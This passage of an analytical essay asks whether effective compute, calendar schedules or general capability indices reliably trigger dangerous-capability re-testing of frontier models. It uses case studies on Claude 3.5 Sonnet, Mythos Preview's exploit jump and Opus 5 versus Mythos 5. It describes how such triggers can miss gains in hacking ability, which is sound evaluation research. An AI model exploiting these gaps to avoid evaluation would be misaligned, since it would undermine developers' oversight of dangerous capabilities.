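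Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI focusing on post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training under the old approach would need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training under the new one. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

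SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove its progress for 18 months. If so, an effective-compute figure defined on pretrained models would have stayed at 1x from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Epoch AI was less sure that these models shared a base and thought OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

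Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position had followed Anthropic's rule and fully tested GPT-4.5 at its release on February 27, 2025. GPT-5 followed on August 7. The 4x condition would almost certainly not have applied, since GPT-5 had used less compute and may have had an older base. The six-month condition would not have required a test until about three weeks after GPT-5's release. Google's condition of three months of fine-tuning progress would have led to a test before the release. OpenAI had dropped its own 2x rule by then.

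Raw training compute would have been a poor guide as well. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A large pretraining run did not guarantee the best model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

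At least one similar case has occurred since. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor made its Composer 1.5 model by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged pretrained base. The reinforcement learning took more compute than pretraining the base. The pretrained model's effective compute would again be exactly 1x.

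Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, partly because post-training compute could not keep growing as fast as it had been. It cites an estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up in eight months. A trigger based on pretraining compute would be more useful once pretraining was growing again, but a developer can't know in advance which kind of progress will come next.

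### Extending the metric

The simplest way to extend effective compute to cover these gains is to add the compute used for reinforcement learning to the total. This would have missed most of the early progress, because when reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. The same increase raises the total 5.5-fold when the two start out equal. Even then, the sum counts an operation spent on reinforcement learning as worth the same as one spent on pretraining, and it doesn't change when a model is given a new tool.

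A compute-equivalent gain can account for tools because it is based on what the finished system can do, but it is difficult to choose what to measure. Without any retraining, the agent scaffold LATS made GPT-3.5 better at a programming test than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this gain was equivalent to more than 10x the training compute. For the same scaffold on a question-answering test, they estimated about 400x, but they used a curve with only two data points and called the estimate very uncertain. Either figure would set off a 4x trigger without helping a developer decide how much of its safety buffer was left.

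For tasks that a model can't attempt without tools, the developer would have to compare two scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues suggest this, but in 2023 they found little data for such comparisons.

The extended metric also loses the main advantage of the original. Heron's developer can read loss every week during pretraining, but to calculate a compute-equivalent gain, it has to run the finished model, with its tools, on tasks related to the threat. By then it has two sets of scores it can compare directly, and converting them into compute only adds error. The conversion is more useful for planning, such as deciding how wide a safety buffer should be.

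### Keeping a calendar rule alongside it

The other response is to keep effective compute as a measure of pretraining and test again after a fixed time, as Anthropic and Google did. A fixed schedule does not require converting later gains into effective compute, and it covers improvements nobody has thought to measure, but those gains can go untested until the next scheduled date.

Heron had its full round of tests in February and got its search tool in June. Under a six-month rule, the next round would be in August. A three-month rule would add a round in May, before the tool arrived, but the one after that would still be in August. Under either rule, customers would have the tool for two months before anyone tested it.

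| Change to the released Heron | Extended metric | Calendar rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a search tool | Catches it in June, if the test tasks reward searching | Catches it in August |
| The developer allows ten times as much thinking | Catches it in June, with a different figure for each task | Catches it in August |
| A customer builds a better scaffold | Misses it unless the developer finds the scaffold and tests it | Catches it at the next test, if the testers use a scaffold as good |
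| Nothing changes | Requires no full test | Requires a test anyway |

A scaffold built by a customer is the hardest case, because the developer may not know about it. Many people can afford to build one, since it takes no training compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers watch how customers use their models and block risky improvements. That could work when customers use a model through the developer's servers, but not when someone has stolen the model or its weights are public.

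Anthropic tried to allow for such changes in advance by leaving headroom in its assessments for someone improving the model in the following months, either through the company's own fine-tuning products or after stealing it. The company also informally forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of tests. It acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. The headroom has to cover any gains made between tests, so a longer interval makes the estimate both harder and more important.

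For a released model, the calendar rule is the better minimum because it doesn't depend on the developer noticing a change. But the developer knows when it is about to add a tool or raise the limit on thinking time, so it can run its automated tests on the new version before customers get it.

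## Whether effective compute predicts changes in dangerous capability

Even if Heron's developer could measure effective compute perfectly and found that Heron 2 had nine times as much as Heron, it still wouldn't know how much better the model had become at hacking or at helping with weapons. To estimate that from effective compute, it would have to assume that effective compute predicts loss, that loss predicts test scores, and that test scores predict what someone could do with the model.

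Effective compute has its strongest link to loss. Developers calculate effective compute from loss, so the link is guaranteed for any model they have already measured. A good ladder can also accurately forecast the loss of a model that hasn't been trained yet. For example, the Beam team's final model matched its predicted performance after a 15-fold increase in compute.

### From loss to test scores

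In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which performance becomes hard to predict from training compute. They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result followed its training compute, first using the log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and then after each step that turns this probability into a score.

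For about 90% of the questions in a science set, the correlation between score and compute was initially above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose Heron gives the correct option a probability of 0.06 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, so it answers correctly. Heron 2 doubles the probability of the correct option to 0.12 but gives that wrong option 0.15, so it answers incorrectly. A scaling law could have predicted the probability of the correct option perfectly and still have been wrong about the score.

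Averaging over many questions smooths out much of this noise. But tests of dangerous capability are often small, like the 35 cybersecurity challenges that Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 4.1.

Scores on whole tests can be irregular too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed an earlier team's results on 46 tasks and sorted the tasks by how scores changed as models grew. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to forecast.

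Some of the trends were missing because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but a trend appeared in another group with a wider spread of losses. A re-testing trigger always has this problem because the loss changes so little between tests. Even a skill that improves reliably over several years may not change clearly from one test to the next.

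Lourie and colleagues reused data from two projects, and they think better methods might make more tasks predictable. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate for any other set of tests, but it shows that a developer has to check each test before relying on a smooth trend.

Another result seems to conflict with this finding. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Both findings can be true, because two models with the same loss may have the same skills even if nobody can predict which skills a lower loss will bring.

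Under Anthropic's old 1x rule, the company would stop training a new model that matched one it could not yet protect. That rule works if equal loss means equal capability. The old 4x trigger and 6x buffer also require the developer to know how fast capability changes as loss falls, which is much harder to determine.

New training data weakens both kinds of rule. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute on different data can perform differently on the same task. The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues used a reading comprehension test to compare models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, and the C4 models looked better when they used computer code. Developers can't avoid the problem by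 keeping their data fixed, since better data was the larger source of efficiency gains in Patel and Han's experiments.

A developer could learn more from the losses on individual tokens than from their average, which can stay the same while a model gets better at predicting chemistry and worse at predicting poetry. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict test scores from token losses. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better on average than a standard curve based on average loss. Heron's developer could keep the token losses it already collects and use them to train a similar predictor. That would require many past test results, though, and few models have been through a full weapons evaluation.

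### Predicting one skill from others

Scores on ordinary benchmarks may be a better guide to dangerous capability than loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%. Within each family, the general factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

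Ruan and colleagues then used these factors to predict scores on harder tasks. For tasks where others had reported sudden jumps in performance, such as unscrambling words, they fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even where the weaker models did little better than chance. Predictions from raw training compute were much less accurate, probably because some model families gain more capability from each operation than others. In May 2024, they also published predictions for future models, and these held up on models released in the following months.

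To put the results on one scale, they asked how much compute a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match a given model on a task:

log(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

P is the model's predicted ability on the task, and b and w describe how that ability rises with the logarithm of compute in the Llama 2 family. If w is 0.5 and P rises by 0.7, equivalent compute grows by a factor of e^1.4, or about four. This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the baseline recipe, but calculated from benchmark scores instead of loss.

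These results support a trigger based on general capability, and partly support one based on effective compute. The team also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two sets of multi-step agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But that test was small, because the researchers held out only the top tenth of models on each benchmark. The tasks were also harmless, and many scores existed for them.

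A general capability factor that explains 80% of the variation in benchmark scores leaves a fifth unexplained, and differences in a dangerous skill may be part of that fifth. *Safetywashing* (2024) measures how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with a general capability factor and with training compute, and finds that scores on many of them can rise just because models become more capable. A developer could measure the same correlations for its tests of hacking or virology. If a test correlates only weakly with general capability, a trigger based on general capability will be unreliable for that threat.

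### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored much higher than an earlier model on one test without reaching the 4x effective compute trigger. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that it solved 64% of problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's most capable model.

In this test, a model works as an agent on an open-source project. It receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, edits several files, runs its code and corrects its mistakes. It succeeds if the finished code passes tests that it can't see. Anthropic based the problems on real changes to such projects.

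| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 38% | 64% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 60.1% | 71.1% |
| Short programming tasks | 84.9% | 92.0% |

Anthropic wrote that the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for its full evaluation protocol. The company tested the model anyway because it still had a lot to learn about evaluations and how often to run them, and because it had voluntarily promised governments that it would do targeted testing before major releases.

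The tests covered weapons knowledge, help for non-experts, hacking challenges and autonomous coding. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested a near-final version, and METR did an initial assessment of the model's autonomy. Anthropic had set cautious warning levels in advance. If the model exceeded one, the company planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, its evaluation leads and outside experts to decide whether more testing or protection was needed. The model's capabilities had increased in risk-relevant areas, but it did not exceed any warning level. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2, the level for models that do not pose a risk of catastrophic harm.

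A critic on an online forum argued that a trigger that allows such a jump is too wide. The critic considered agentic coding an unusually good measure of a model's ability to act on its own, and thought a near doubling of the score should probably have made testing compulsory. "Near doubling" slightly overstates a 1.7-fold rise, but the 26-point increase was larger than the 17-point gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and the bigger Claude 3 Opus on the same test. The test also resembled the one Anthropic used to evaluate autonomous capabilities, so the company can't easily dismiss it as irrelevant to safety.

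The jump from 38% to 64% doesn't prove that Anthropic's figure was wrong, because scores change fastest in the middle of a test's range. With the index formula and the steepness used earlier for Heron, a 4x step adds about 8.8 points of ability, which lifts a score of 38% to about 60% but a score of 5% only to 11%. On a slightly steeper test, a rise from 38% to 64% would take less than a 4x step.

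Another defence is that the rule was meant to catch a model before it became dangerous, not to catch every large improvement. The voluntary tests found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still below the warning levels. Anthropic's policy at the time also required tests every three months, so the model could not have gone untested for long.

Anthropic's own explanation was that the gains in risk-related areas were consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied. This is less convincing as a defence because Anthropic's 2024 definition of effective compute still included improvements from fine-tuning, so the effective compute figure should already have reflected them.

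The case shows that a large gain in a skill that matters for safety can come with less than a 4x increase in effective compute. It does not show that the trigger missed a dangerous model. How well effective compute predicted the gain is unknown, because Anthropic published neither the exact increase in effective compute nor a forecast of the coding score. The gain would be unsurprising if effective compute had grown 3.9x, but it would be a serious problem for the metric if the increase were only 1.2x.

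The critic suggested settling such questions by having Anthropic predict a new model's scores in advance and promise to reconsider the trigger if the model beat any prediction about dangerous capabilities by 10% or more. This is better than choosing a smaller multiple, because a developer would learn something from every model.

### The buffer Anthropic could not confirm

Anthropic's first policy already included predictions of this kind. It promised a 6x buffer, which amounts to predicting that a model that only just passes as safe would need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and said this was because its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions".

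Suppose Heron solves 10% of the tasks in a warning test, and the developer believes a model that solves 50% could give an attacker serious help. To reach 50%, Heron's odds of success must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase. If the odds grow in proportion to effective compute, the model needs 9x as much, and the buffer is wide enough. If they grow in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of 1.5, it needs only 4.3x as much, and the developer could cross the threshold shortly after the next test.

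The developer would need scores from several models to tell those two curves apart. Its assumption that 50% marks the threshold would also have to be correct, and nobody can confirm that without a model that has crossed the threshold. A developer that has never trained such a model can only extrapolate, and the research on downstream scores gives little reason to trust a long extrapolation on a single test.

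Anthropic had some reason to rely on capabilities improving smoothly with scale in 2024, when its models were still at ASL-2. But it used this general pattern in place of a prediction about one specific domain, where the pattern could fail.

### Mythos Preview and the jump in exploits

In April 2026, two months after dropping the 4x rule, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting software flaws. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as run an attacker's commands. The reported jump is a test of whether effective compute predicts changes in hacking ability.

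Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, released two months later, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partial control another 29 times.

The improvement was real, but the count of 181 successes exaggerates its breadth. In the system card's version of the test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes to start from, but almost every successful run used the same two bugs. Anthropic then removed those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could use four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, the score rose only from 0.67 to 0.83.

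Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a broader estimate by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up in cyber capabilities, which were already improving rapidly across models.

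Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

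The jump in exploits apparently came with a jump in general ability, which is the important point for a trigger. According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That puts the model about five months ahead in general ability, well within Epoch AI's interval for cybersecurity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

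A trigger based on general capability would therefore probably have worked here. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, two months of normal progress plus 5.8 points would put Mythos Preview about eight points ahead of Opus 4.6, enough to set off a seven-point trigger. The index figure is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on the model at which Anthropic split the trend.

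Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether effective compute would have worked as well. The company published no figure for it. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to specific advances by human researchers but did not describe them, so readers can't tell whether those advances improved pretraining, which would have counted toward effective compute, or were applied after it.

The timing of the test would also have mattered. Epoch AI distinguishes between an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. A developer that had tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the hacking ability of the model it released.

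### Opus 5 and the limits of general ability

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the better counterexample. On its general index, Anthropic gave it 162.1 points and Claude Mythos 5 161.3. The margins of error are about four points or more either way, so the two models were effectively tied. In cybersecurity they were not:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: any progress on a target | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
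| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company deliberately avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but that it improved at them anyway because it became more capable in general. The table supports both parts of this explanation. General capability raised the model's cyber skill substantially but did not alone determine its level. Opus 5 closed almost all of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in making any progress against open-source software, but less than a third of the gap in producing complete exploits.

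A trigger could have missed a rise in dangerous capability if the models had come in the opposite order. Suppose a developer fully tests a model like Opus 5 and then trains one like Mythos 5. The general index falls by 0.8 points, so no test is due, even though the share of attempts that end in a full Firefox exploit rises from 52% to 88%.

Whether that would be a dangerous mistake depends on the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 in simulated company networks, and Anthropic reports the findings. In one network, the model completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small companies with weak security. The difference between the two models would be bigger for an attacker who needs a new exploit for a well-defended browser.

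Training choices may not fully explain the gap. Mythos Preview reportedly had no security training either, yet it was very good at exploits. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that size also matters, because bigger models improve more on the hardest and most dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. If that is right, pretraining effective compute could predict exploit skill better than a general index does, and Mythos 5 might have had far more pretraining effective compute than Opus 5 despite their tied scores. This remains a guess because Anthropic has published neither model's size nor its effective compute, but the company could check it from its own records.

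Developers can also deliberately reduce a dangerous skill. ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. This is probably good for safety, but it makes past models a worse guide to future ones. A developer that estimated its buffer from models with suppressed skills would underestimate the risk from the next model it trained without suppression.

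### From test scores to real ability

The last link is the hardest to check, because it requires comparing test scores with realistic work. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores on biology benchmarks, but the models gave novices no clear advantage.

In a more recent example, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project on their own. They had to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. In one attempt it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced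 no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours.

Three runs are too few to measure how much better Mythos 5 is, and a later version of Opus 5 might have done better. But the result led Anthropic to reinterpret the test scores and conclude that Opus 5 was less capable overall than Mythos 5 at work relevant to new biological weapons. A trigger based on those automated tests would have ranked the two models as equal.

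In this case, the scores overstated the weaker model's capability. Scores can also understate capability, for instance if a model refuses dangerous questions. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used internal methods to get answers without refusals, but still warned that the results might underestimate the capability of a version trained only to be helpful.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

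These cases are single examples, and judging a trigger requires error rates. To define them, we count a change as "material" if, in at least one field, a full evaluation puts the new model above a warning level that the last fully tested model had not reached.

- A missed alarm is a material change without a trigger. A test that comes only after the model has crossed the capability threshold should count as a missed alarm too.
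- A false alarm is a trigger without a material change.

The missed-alarm rate is the number of missed alarms divided by the number of material changes. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases with no material change.

Suppose Heron's developer fully tests 40 new models, whatever their effective compute, and finds ten material changes. It can then work out how different triggers would have done. These numbers are invented:

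| Step | Changes caught | Missed alarms | False alarms | Missed-alarm rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9 | 1 | 15 | 10% | 50% |
| 4x | 7 | 3 | 7 | 30% | 23% |
| 6x | 5 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 6x to 4x prevents two missed alarms but adds four false ones. Lowering it again to 2x prevents another two but adds eight more false alarms, so the developer has to decide whether preventing one missed alarm is worth four unnecessary rounds of testing. It probably is if the first stage of testing is automated and cheap.

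To measure real error rates, a developer would need to record, for each new model and the last one fully tested before it:

- the growth in effective compute, with the baseline recipe, the test text and the margin of error
- the results of full evaluations of both models, on the same tasks and with equally good elicitation
- the warning levels and the predicted scores, both written down before the tests
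- any changes in post-training, tools or inference compute
- any training meant to add or suppress a dangerous skill

The record must also include models that did not reach the trigger. A developer that tests only the models that reach it will find every false alarm but will miss any model that gained dangerous capabilities without reaching it. The developer could also test a random sample of the models below the trigger.

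Public evidence is far from enough to show whether effective compute predicts changes in dangerous capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 were both below the 4x trigger. Anthropic tested them anyway and found no reason to raise its level of concern, so they count as two cases without a false alarm. They don't help estimate the missed-alarm rate, because neither was a material change, and Opus 4.1 had only automated tests. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra were much larger changes, but neither company published its model's effective compute.

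Even a careful developer would need years to show that its missed-alarm rate was low. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%, it would need about 29 material changes with no missed alarms. At three material changes a year, that would take almost ten years, and its recipes and tests would change several times in that period. Companies could pool their records, but only if they measured effective compute in the same way.

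A developer can learn faster how effective compute relates to dangerous capabilities if it records how much each test score changed, instead of only whether the score crossed a threshold. After testing a dozen models, it might find that a fourfold increase in effective compute usually raises the score on a hacking test by about ten points but once raised it by 25. It could then set its warning level at least 25 points below the score it considers dangerous.
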